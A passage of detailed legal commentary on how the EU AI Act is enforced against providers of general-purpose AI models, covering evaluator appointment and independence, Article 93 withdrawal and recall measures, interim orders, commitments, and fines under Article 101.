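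Uuk supported the power for the first of these reasons, but CCIA Europe and BSA wanted the Commission to drop it. CCIA Europe argued that providers need logs to meet their cybersecurity duty under Article 55, and that data protection or financial regulators may require them too. BSA objected that a provider without logs could not verify that the evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. Without logs, an intruder who stole an evaluator's login details might also leave no trace on the provider's side.

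The Actuarial Association of Europe raised a more serious objection. Inspectors normally keep a record of what they examined, and without one the Commission may find it harder to prove how it reached its findings if it later orders measures against the provider. The Commission can solve this by keeping its own log, but the provider would then have to trust a record made by the authority investigating it.

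The Commission changed little in the final version. The draft referred to requiring providers "to disable and remove" logging measures, but the final version refers only to disabling them, so a provider does not have to remove the logging tools from its systems. BSA had suggested that both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance. The regulation allows this, since the Commission does not have to use its power to have logging disabled, and an agreed protocol would be the sensible solution in most cases. For example, a neutral third party could keep the logs sealed until the evaluation is over.

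### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The experts must meet the Article 68(2) criteria for members of the scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from every provider of AI systems or models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The regulation does not add specific technical requirements. The Actuarial Association of Europe had suggested strong statistical expertise and knowledge of model validation. Uuk had suggested familiarity with adversarial testing and a track record of independent technical assessments. The Commission can still include such criteria when it advertises for experts.

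It can find them in four ways:

- through an open call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria stated in the call;
- from a standing list drawn up after such a call, without a further selection procedure;
- by directly appointing members of the scientific panel;
- through a public procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

The standing list could save a lot of time. Without it, the Commission might have to advertise for experts and assess their applications while a model it is concerned about is already in use.

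CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel, because one of the panel's core tasks is to alert the Office to systemic risks. A member who had voted for an alert could then test the same model, with an interest in being proved right. The Commission could hardly rule out such appointments, since Article 92 expressly allows them. But it can choose members who had no part in the alert, and a provider would have good reason to complain if it did not.

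#### Independence

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider. It must also consider earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider in question or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically rules an expert out. Experts must remain independent throughout their appointment and make a declaration of interest.

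The rules on contracts are milder than those of some other EU bodies. Uuk noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. He also warned that a focus on contracts could miss research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. The reference to shared "resources" might cover some of these.

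Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Uuk therefore proposed ignoring experts' past ties until 2 August 2028, so that people could move from industry into evaluation, while banning current ties from the start. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an evaluation before taking a job with a provider, to keep them from writing favourable reports in the hope of being hired.

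The Commission added the declaration of interest, which Uuk said was missing from the draft, but not the waiting period. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission to publish declarations by experts outside the panel. Panel members' declarations are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and members may not work for or have a contract with a provider during their renewable two-year terms.

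#### Confidentiality

Experts must keep sensitive information confidential and intact, and make it available to the Commission. They have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after their work ends. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, suitable information security procedures. The expert must then maintain these procedures throughout the appointment.

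CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to make these procedures an absolute condition. It also wanted strict rules on deleting data, and worried that one expert could evaluate several competing companies and reveal a trade secret. The final version does not prohibit an expert from evaluating competitors, but the Commission must now take earlier appointments into account. The text also extends Article 78(2) of the AI Act to the experts. That provision limits authorities to strictly necessary data, and requires them to protect the data and delete them when they are no longer needed.

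#### Objecting to an expert

CCIA Europe also complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert, even though a provider may know something the Commission has missed, such as the expert's ties to a competitor or an old lawsuit. The final version lets a provider submit reasoned observations if it believes an expert does not meet the criteria. An objection does not automatically stop the work, and it is unclear whether the provider will learn the expert's name before the evaluation starts.

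The Commission may end an appointment if:

- a material change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence;
- the expert fails to keep adequate measures in place to protect confidential information;
- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

This standard is hard for the provider to meet because it usually cannot see an expert's contracts or bank statements. Even if the provider meets it, the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to. A provider could still argue in court that the Commission based a later decision on the work of an expert who was not independent.

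The rule on providers' observations, Article 3(6)(c), also contains a mistake. It refers to observations submitted under paragraph 4, but that paragraph covers data protection and security, and the right to submit observations is in paragraph 5. The Slovenian version, on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page, has the same error, so it is not a slip in the English translation. Somebody probably inserted a paragraph late in the drafting and forgot to update the reference. A court would almost certainly read it as meaning paragraph 5, because the clause makes no sense otherwise, but the Commission should correct it.

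#### Evaluators inside the company

The Commission is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the subject. The AI Office wants to discuss how long such access should last, how to settle disputes about its scope, and what evaluators may publish. It is also asking whether a regulator such as the Office could grade evaluators.

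The AI Office has already started working out how to assess the evaluators that providers use for their own safety testing under Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system at a workshop on 15 July. The scores would cover evaluators' qualifications and independence, including financial independence from the provider.

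These scores would not determine whom the Commission appoints under Article 92, but the Commission will recruit from much the same small group of people. Embedded evaluations could also affect later arguments about access, because a provider that has already given outsiders employee-like access for its own safety testing will struggle to explain why the Commission's experts cannot have it.

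## Ordering fixes, restrictions, withdrawal or recall

An evaluation may reveal that a model is dangerous, but the European Commission has to use Article 93 of the AI Act to get the problem fixed or the model taken off the market. According to its *Article 93* page, the Commission can request compliance measures under point (a), risk mitigation under point (b), and restriction, withdrawal or recall under point (c). Every request must be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before a request is made. It does not have to consult the AI Board, although it must do so before an evaluation.

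### Compliance measures

Under point (a), the Commission can ask a provider to take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. It might ask the provider to adopt a proper copyright policy, publish a missing training summary or appoint an authorised representative in the EU. It does not have to evaluate the model first. In the Tallinn firm example, the supplier had given documentation only to its forty largest customers, so the Commission could ask it to send the documentation to the rest.

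Point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, so the Commission cannot use point (a) to make a provider carry out adversarial testing, report a serious incident or protect its model weights from theft. The Act does not explain this omission. Perhaps the legislature thought it fairly easy to tell from documents whether a provider has a copyright policy, but did not want the Commission to decide what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity without examining the matter more closely.

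The Commission can also respond to a breach of Article 55 by fining the provider for the breach itself, requesting mitigation after an evaluation, or restricting the model. All of these take more work than asking the provider by letter to do the missing tests.

### Risk mitigation

Point (b) lets the Commission request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The evaluation has to produce real evidence, though not proof that harm will occur. A qualified alert from the scientific panel or alarming results from the provider's own tests can prompt an evaluation, but neither is enough to meet this standard. The evaluation could easily take months, since it involves consulting the AI Board, obtaining access to the model and testing it.

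The Commission does not need to show that the provider broke any rule. A company that has fully followed the code of practice can still receive a request if evaluators find a risk that it missed.

In practice, point (b) covers only the most advanced models, because the Act ties systemic risk to their capabilities. If a much less capable model turned out to be unusually good at designing poisons, the Commission would probably have to rely on point (c).

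The Act does not list possible mitigation measures. The Commission could ask for stricter filters, identity checks on certain users, or further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests. It could also ask for better protection of the weights if evaluators found that they were easy to steal and that the stolen model would pose a systemic risk. An evaluation can therefore allow the Commission to act on some security failures that point (a) does not cover.

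### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Point (c) allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The only stated condition is that the request must be necessary and appropriate.

#### Whether the Commission needs an evaluation first

The wording suggests that point (c) does not require an evaluation. The legislature included that requirement in point (b), and courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate. This reading also makes practical sense. If a company outside the EU refuses to appoint a representative and ignores every letter, testing its model would add nothing to the case for withdrawal.

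But on this reading, oddly, the Commission would need an evaluation before asking for a better filter, but not before removing the model from the market. A provider could argue that the Commission must evaluate the model first when it acts because of a systemic risk, since otherwise the Commission could escape the condition in point (b) by choosing the harsher measure. This argument is good in cases about risk, but much weaker where the provider has refused to comply.

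Proportionality will often lead to the same result. A measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be the mildest of the equally effective options, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. A late training summary would hardly justify a withdrawal, though years of refusing to publish one might. If the Commission wants to remove a model because it is dangerous, it has to explain why better safeguards would not be enough, which is hard without having tested the model.

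#### Why a provider cannot ignore a "request"

Article 93 uses the word "request" even for a recall. The current Article 101(1)(c) makes these requests enforceable by allowing the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. EU courts look at the legal effects of an act more than its title, so a provider should be able to challenge such a request in court.

Unlike Articles 91 and 92, Article 93 does not require the Commission to state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and the procedural regulation does not prescribe a formal decision for measures. Article 94 fills part of this gap by extending Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation to providers of general-purpose models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to hear the company first.

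The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger tools for the AI systems it supervises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* page, the Office orders measures by decision, sets a reasonable period for carrying them out, and can impose daily penalty payments until the company complies. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments for models, but Uuk noted that neither the Act nor the draft procedural regulation set out when the Commission could impose them, what procedure it would follow, or the maximum amount. The final regulation does not either.

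A provider that refuses to withdraw a model therefore risks a large fine, but probably not a daily penalty. If the model earned enough, the provider might keep selling it and pay the fine. The Commission could then try to fine it again for the continued refusal, but it could not itself switch off the model or use Article 93 to make a cloud company do so.

### What the measures could mean for a model

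Article 3 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means any measure aiming to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act does not define restriction, but it defines "making available on the market" for both systems and models as supplying them for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

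The most natural solution is to apply the definitions for AI systems to models by analogy. What those definitions mean in practice then depends on how the provider distributes the model.

| Measure | Model served through an API | Model whose weights anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Supply it only to vetted EU customers, or switch off certain functions | Put the download behind an identity check, or offer only a less capable version |
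| Withdrawal | Stop supplying it in the EU | Delete the official download and ask other websites to remove their copies |
| Recall | Disable it for existing EU customers, including on cloud partners' servers | Ask everyone who has a copy to delete or replace it |

Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the EU market, so a provider could keep selling a withdrawn model elsewhere. The request needs to specify which versions it covers, because versions from the same large pre-training run count as one model. A request to withdraw "the model" could therefore also affect a later version in which the provider had fixed the problem.

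#### A model served through an API

Suppose a company in Toronto supplies a model to 6,000 European businesses through an API. Evaluators find that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water utility, and that its filters miss one attempt in five. The Commission requests better filters under point (b). The company installs them, but in a second round of testing they still miss one attempt in eight. The Commission then asks the company to restrict the model to vetted customers and, when that fails too, to withdraw it.

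The Toronto company could comply within hours, because its customers do not have copies of the model. For the same reason, withdrawal is hard to distinguish from recall here. Customers use the model by sending it prompts, so stopping the supply also cuts off existing customers. If the Commission wants to block only new customers, it should say so in the request. If a cloud partner also runs the model, the company needs a contract that lets it have that copy disabled.

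Withdrawal would be much harder on the downstream providers. If a Danish firm's customer-service tool ran on the model, the tool would stop working. The firm would have to find another model, rewrite its instructions, test the tool again and perhaps renegotiate its prices. If the tool were a high-risk AI system, replacing the model might count as a "substantial modification", which could require a new conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply.

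Article 93 does not give the Danish firm a right to advance notice, a hearing or compensation. The firm would also have trouble challenging the request in the EU courts, because it would generally have to show that the request concerns it directly and individually, and many other firms would be in the same position.

The two sides in the consultation on the procedural regulation drew opposite conclusions from this dependence. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) warned that urgent orders against a model could affect a broad range of applications built on it. Uuk argued that the Commission must be able to act quickly because a faulty model can harm many downstream firms and their users.

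Both points are valid, and they mostly affect how the Commission should carry out a withdrawal. A proportionate request would usually stop new sales at once but give existing customers some weeks to switch. If the model were helping people attack water utilities every day, the Commission could reasonably refuse to allow that time.

#### A model whose weights anyone can download

Suppose a company in Singapore published its model's weights in March under a permissive open-source licence. By October, people have downloaded them 400,000 times, and dozens of other websites host copies. The company can delete its own download page the day it receives a request, but it cannot disable the copies. It may also be unable to withdraw permission to use them, since some widely used licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable.

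CCIA Europe warned that urgent orders could be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models. But a recall request could still be useful and possible to obey. Recall is defined as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system, so the measure doesn't have to succeed. A company that published a warning, contacted its known customers and asked other websites to remove the files could probably comply even if many copies survived. The Commission would also struggle to show the intent or negligence needed for a fine.

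A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, takes a similar approach to AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It calls for corrective measures when people get around the safeguards, but only if the measures are reasonable given how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". The recital concerns a ban on certain AI systems, so a court could apply it to models only by analogy.

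Downstream firms would be affected less than in the API case. A firm that runs its own copy could keep its tool running, because the request binds only the model's provider. The authorities could still act against the tool if it broke the rules for AI systems. But anyone who wanted to use the model for an attack could also keep using it. For open models, the Commission can achieve far more before the provider publishes the weights than afterwards.

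### Binding commitments

A provider can sometimes avoid a request by offering a solution of its own. Under Article 93(3), the Commission may accept commitments, make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is possible only if:

- the provider's model has systemic risk;
- the provider makes the offer during the structured dialogue that may precede a measure;
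- the commitments are to implement mitigation measures against a systemic risk at EU level.

The Toronto company, for example, could offer to verify the identity of customers who use the model for security work and to have outsiders retest its filters every three months. A provider of a smaller model could not settle a dispute about its copyright policy in this way, although it could still promise improvements and hope that the AI Office closes the matter. Even the Toronto company depends on the Office to start the dialogue.

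The Omnibus gave more leeway to companies whose AI systems the Office supervises. Any operator under investigation may offer commitments to comply with any relevant provision of the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75b* page shows.

#### What commitments end

The declaration that there are "no further grounds for action" presumably stops the Commission from requesting other measures against the same risk. It is less clear whether the declaration also protects the provider from a fine for past conduct. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account when setting a fine, which suggests that a provider can make commitments and still be fined. A provider would be wise to ask the Commission to state in its decision which conduct the decision covers.

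It is also unclear what happens if the provider breaks its commitments. For AI systems, Article 75c expressly allows a fine for this. Article 101, which applies to models, lists four grounds for a fine, and breaking a commitment is not among them. The Commission could argue that a provider that disobeys a decision under Article 93(3) infringes the Act itself. It would be safer to request the promised measures under point (b) and fine the provider if it does not comply. This takes longer, but the Commission would already have much of the evidence if it had evaluated the model before the dialogue.

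#### When the Commission can reopen a case

Under Article 6(2) of the procedural regulation, the European Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed without a fine. The reasons include:

- the measures it requested have not worked;
- the provider has not respected its binding commitments;
- the Commission closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly.

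The word "including" means the Commission can also reopen a case for other reasons. The March draft allowed reopening "at any time", as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported. CCIA Europe objected that this would leave companies in permanent legal uncertainty, and suggested allowing reopening only when significant new evidence appeared. The Commission deleted "at any time" but did not make the list of reasons exhaustive, so the change makes little practical difference. The time limits on fines still protect providers from very late cases.

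Article 6(2) does not fit commitments well, because it concerns proceedings that may end in a fine, and a provider can make commitments before the Commission has opened any. The Commission would then have to open proceedings for the first time, rather than reopen them, despite having declared that there were no further grounds for action. It would surely claim that right if the provider had broken its commitments, but neither the Act nor the regulation expressly grants it. For AI systems, Article 75b avoids the problem by listing the grounds for reopening next to the rule on commitments.

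The regulation also refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", although Article 93(3) covers commitments and the Commission requests measures under Article 93(1). The German version on the Future of Life Institute's website has the same mistake.

### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, the Commission may by decision order urgent interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings that may end in a fine. These measures include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". Article 93 does not mention this power. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

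The Commission would want the power to issue interim orders for cases such as the release of downloadable weights. Suppose a company that already offers a model through an API announces on Monday that it will publish the weights on Friday. On Tuesday, an employee sends the AI Office documents suggesting that the company skipped the adversarial testing required by Article 55. The AI Office could not finish an evaluation by Friday, and once people had downloaded the weights, nobody could retrieve the copies. An interim order would let the Commission stop the release while it investigates.

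#### The conditions

The English text requires urgency "due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds" of public interest that the Act covers. The wording is clumsy because grounds cannot be damaged. The German version links serious damage only to health, and treats safety requirements and the public interest as separate reasons for urgency. On that reading, the Commission would not have to show a risk of serious damage in every case. All language versions are equally valid, so a court would have to compare them and consider the purpose of the clause.

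The odd wording probably comes from Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets authorities act without first hearing a company when the matter is urgent. That provision uses very similar wording, referring to "health or safety requirements or other grounds relating to the public interests", and the phrase makes sense there.

The apparent infringement can concern any part of the Act, including Article 55. If a provider has complied with all its duties but its model still turns out to be dangerous, the Commission has to use Article 93 instead.

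The clause does not require an evaluation, and it sets no maximum duration for an order. It applies only before the Commission opens proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, because investigations of complex models may take a long time and a serious risk can emerge during them. The Commission kept the limit, and the regulation does not specify what happens to an existing order once proceedings begin.

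Uuk also asked for confirmation that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The Commission did not add this, but the wording largely covers it. "Making available" includes later supply as well as the first, so the Commission can stop further supply of a model that customers are already using.

#### Whether the Commission could create this power

The clause was already in the March draft. PPC Land quoted from it at the time, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described the same conditions as in the final version. A note on the draft by the law firm CMS reported the power without questioning its legal basis. BSA criticised many other parts of the draft but did not mention this clause.

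CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the clause. It argued that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements, and that the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation grant such powers only over AI systems. If the clause stayed, CCIA Europe wanted it to include a right to be heard and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission added neither. The demand for a hearing was partly unnecessary, because Article 94 of the Act already extends the hearing rules in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation to model providers, including their exception for urgent cases.

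The objection about legal basis is more serious. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use an implementing act to set out how a law works in practice, but not to add to it. The procedural regulation relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) concerns evaluations, and Article 101(6) allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order issued before those proceedings begin, without an evaluation, does not fit easily under either article.

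The recitals do not mention interim measures. Recital 2 only preserves the Commission's ability to investigate and "request measures" before it opens proceedings. In other fields, including competition law, the EU legislature has expressly granted the power to order interim measures. The Commission used that power in 2026 to make Meta restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*.

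CCIA Europe's comparison with AI systems is only partly right. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page confirms that the Omnibus gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems, but not over models. However, Article 93(1)(c) of the Act lets the Commission request the withdrawal of a model.

That provision is also the best argument for the clause. If the Commission may ask a provider to withdraw a model permanently without evaluating it first, it can presumably ask for a temporary halt too. Article 5(3) would then limit an existing power by requiring urgency, an apparent infringement and a formal decision. Article 94 supports this view, because it would make little sense to extend the exception for urgent cases to model providers if the Commission could never take urgent measures against them.

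Uuk defended the clause as an application of the precautionary principle and an indispensable part of credible product safety law. These are good policy reasons for having such a power, but they do not show that the Commission had the legal authority to create it. The committee of Member State representatives that gave its opinion on the regulation could not supply a missing legal basis either.

The Commission has a decent case for temporarily stopping the supply of a model, because Article 93(1)(c) allows the same result. Its case would be much weaker if it ordered a provider to change its security practices without an evaluation. Article 93(1)(a) does not cover Article 55, and point (b) requires an evaluation, so the Commission would be exercising a power that the legislature withheld.

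The legal basis also matters for enforcement. Article 101 allows fines for disobeying a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention interim orders under the procedural regulation. If Article 5(3) were a separate power, a provider could argue that the Commission cannot fine it merely for ignoring an interim order. The Commission could avoid most of this problem by basing any interim order on both Article 93(1)(c) and Article 5(3), and by explaining why a milder measure would come too late.

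Companies had until October 2026 to challenge the procedural regulation directly. A provider that receives an interim order can still challenge that order and argue that Article 5(3) is unlawful, but it would normally have to obey the order in the meantime.

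## Fines and the provider's rights

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models, which gives them a stronger reason to comply with the AI Office. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is billions of euros. Providers have more detailed rights when they face a fine than when they are asked to fix or withdraw a model, even though a withdrawal can cost them more.

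### What the Commission can fine

The consolidated text of Article 101 on the European Commission's website lists four grounds for a fine:

- infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failing to comply with an Article 91 request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

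Article 101 does not specify which provisions are "relevant". They must include the duties in Articles 53 to 55, and probably the duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. They do not include the voluntary code of practice, so the Commission has to prove a breach of the Act itself even to fine a signatory that has stopped following the code.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to let the AI Office test a model, even if the model later turns out to be harmless and well documented.

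The maximum fine is the same for a misleading answer as for releasing a dangerous model without testing it. The Act's general rules on fines, in Article 99, set a separate maximum for giving public authorities false information, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Article 99 does not govern fines for general-purpose models, but it may be the source of Christoph's mistaken 1% figure.

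The Commission can impose a fine on any of the four grounds only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice has interpreted the same words in competition and data protection cases, holding that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it sincerely believed it was acting legally. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that a lawyer's mistaken advice did not protect a company from a fine.

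If EU courts apply the same test here, a provider that never wrote a copyright policy will have no excuse. Fault is harder to show where the duty is vague, such as the duty to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. A provider that followed the code and recorded its reasons could plausibly argue that it was not negligent, even if evaluators later found a weakness.

### How large a fine can be

A fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for providers with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for providers with higher turnover.

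| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph.

The flat amount could be ruinous for a small company. A provider with an annual turnover of €10 million could be fined up to one and a half times that turnover. Article 99 limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 has no such rule. Small providers have to rely on the requirement that every fine be proportionate.

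The "preceding financial year" is presumably the year before the Commission's decision, as in competition law. The choice of year matters because some AI companies' revenue multiplies within a few years. If a provider's turnover was €5 billion when it broke the rules and €20 billion in the year before the decision, the maximum fine would be €600 million instead of €150 million.

It is less clear whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers". Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Act now also refers elsewhere to providers "forming part of the same undertaking", a broader term that can cover a whole group. A subsidiary's lawyers could cite this difference to argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. The Commission would probably answer that EU courts count group turnover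 in competition cases, since otherwise a company could reduce its fines by moving its models into a small subsidiary. I expect this would persuade a court.

The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must be proportionate and appropriate, but large enough to deter. The Commission must also consider binding commitments under Article 93(3) and commitments made in codes of practice.

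Article 101 does not specify whether such commitments reduce or increase a fine. The natural reading is that a provider that made commitments and tried to keep them should pay less. But if a provider signed the code and secretly ignored it, its signature could count against it by showing that it knew what good practice required.

Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation contains a formula or a starting percentage for setting fines. Providers can calculate the maximum fine but have little basis for estimating a likely one until the Commission has decided a few cases.

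#### Periodic penalty payments

The mention of periodic penalty payments in Article 101 looks like a drafting leftover, because Article 101(1) authorises only fines and the rule on court review also mentions only fines. The procedural regulation nevertheless sets a limitation period for such payments.

Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in the procedural regulation. He rightly argued that a one-off fine may not make a provider comply promptly, but only the legislature can create a new penalty.

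### Conduct in the first year

The duties on providers started to apply a year before the fines did. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapters on models and penalties apply from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for these providers. Neither the Act nor the procedural regulation settles whether the Commission can now fine a provider for something it did during that year.

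The problem concerns only breaches of the duties themselves. The AI Office could not make formal requests before 2 August 2026, so no provider could have disobeyed one.

The Commission could defend such fines by arguing that the duties were already binding in the first year. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also describes them that way. Anyone who read the Act in 2024 could find the rules, the maximum fine and the date when fines would start. The limitation rule also lets the Commission fine conduct from the previous five years, with no exception for the first year.

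A provider could cite Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in reply, which prohibits a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of the offence. EU courts apply this principle to the Commission's competition fines. Since Article 101 of the AI Act did not apply before August 2026, the applicable fine for earlier infringements was arguably zero.

Statements from the time do not resolve this. DLA Piper wrote that the Act postponed penalties for model providers until 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported the Commission's statement that it could impose penalties only from that date. Both concern when the Commission can impose a fine, not what conduct the fine can cover.

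The provider's argument is stronger where the conduct ended before 2 August 2026. If a provider reported a serious incident five months late, in June 2026, a fine would punish a completed act that carried no fine at the time.

Most breaches will not raise this problem, because they continue until the provider corrects them. A provider that has had no copyright policy since September 2025 is still breaking the Act, and the Commission can fine it for the period since 2 August 2026. The Commission would be safest leaving the earlier months out of the breach's duration, but it could still use them as evidence that the provider had long known about the problem.

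Companies that signed the code can also cite in their defence the first-year grace period that the European Commission offered them. EU law protects expectations based on precise assurances from an authority, so a fine for shortcomings covered by the grace period would be hard to justify.

### Rights against measures in general

Article 94 gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Recital 164 (reprinted on Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* page) describes these rights as a safeguard "where needed" beyond those in the Act. They therefore matter most where the Act has no detailed procedure, as with requests to fix, restrict or withdraw a model.

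Article 18, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), covers "any measure, decision or order". The authority must:

- state the exact grounds for the measure;
- communicate it to the company without delay, with information about the available remedies and their deadlines;
- give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before taking the measure, unless urgency makes this impossible;
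- after an urgent measure, hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

These rules apply to model providers "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. For example, Article 18 refers to remedies under Member State law. National courts cannot annul Commission acts, so the Commission has to tell the provider about remedies in the EU courts instead.

It is uncertain whether the Commission must also hear a provider before it demands access to a model. AI & Partners, the Dutch business association that criticised employee-level access, complained that the draft procedural regulation gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. According to PPC Land, the association relied on Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy.

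Article 94 provides a partial answer. A decision demanding access is literally a "decision", so the provider should have 10 working days to comment. The Commission could object that the legislature designed Article 18 for measures such as sales bans, and that inspectors do not normally hold a hearing before they ask for evidence. A provider that loses this argument can still ask the EU courts to suspend the decision, but it would need to act quickly.

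Fines have a procedure of their own:

| | Measures in general | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Article 94, with Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation | Article 101 and Articles 5 to 9 of the procedural regulation |
| Minimum time to respond | 10 working days | 21 days |
| Hearing after the decision | Possible in urgent cases | Not allowed |
| Access to the file | No specific rules | Detailed rules |
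| Review by the EU courts | Legality | Legality and the amount |

A provider facing a withdrawal may want to see the evidence as much as one facing a fine, but no specific rules govern its access to the file. It could rely directly on Article 41 of the Charter, which gives everyone a right of access to their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality interests.

### Proceedings that may end in a fine

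#### Opening and closing a case

Under the procedural regulation, the European Commission "may" open proceedings over conduct listed in Article 101. The regulation sets no minimum level of suspicion and does not require a public announcement. The Commission can use its other powers first, so it may already have most of its evidence when it opens proceedings.

Opening proceedings restarts the limitation period and ends the period in which the Commission can order interim measures under the regulation. Once proceedings are open, the Commission must adopt a decision to close the case if it finds no grounds for a fine.

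CCIA Europe opposed the complainant's right to be heard before the Commission closes a case, arguing that the Commission should decide on the evidence it already has. Uuk welcomed the rule because downstream firms bear much of the harm when a model does not comply with the rules but have little commercial leverage over its provider. The rule places little burden on the accused provider, since the complainant can comment but cannot stop the Commission from closing the case.

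Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluation findings and to let civil society groups and researchers submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation includes neither proposal. The Commission may ask companies which parts of a decision are confidential, a step that would make most sense before publication, but the regulation does not require it to publish anything.

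#### Preliminary findings and the reply

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The regulation does not list what the findings must contain. In competition cases, the Commission cannot base a fine on an accusation that the company had no chance to answer, and the same should apply here.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply must be in an official EU language, and supporting documents in any other language need a faithful translation. The people who submit the reply must also prove in writing that they are authorized to act for the provider.

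The draft set a minimum of 14 days. CCIA Europe called this disproportionately short for such complex technology and asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in difficult cases. The Commission added a week, making the minimum 21 days. It can also set a longer deadline from the start or grant an extension if the provider gives good reasons. But neither is guaranteed, and 21 days is short for repeating a complicated model evaluation.

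The reply may not exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. Annexes do not count towards this limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The Commission's preliminary findings have no page limit.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex cases, but the final regulation does not give it that power. The annexes make the limit less of a problem, since a provider can attach its test results and explain them in the main text. Exceptions would still be sensible. If the findings ran to 300 pages and covered four models, a provider could reasonably argue that it needed more than 50 pages to answer them. The law firm CMS described the rights of defence in the draft as "tightly structured", which is also true of the final version.

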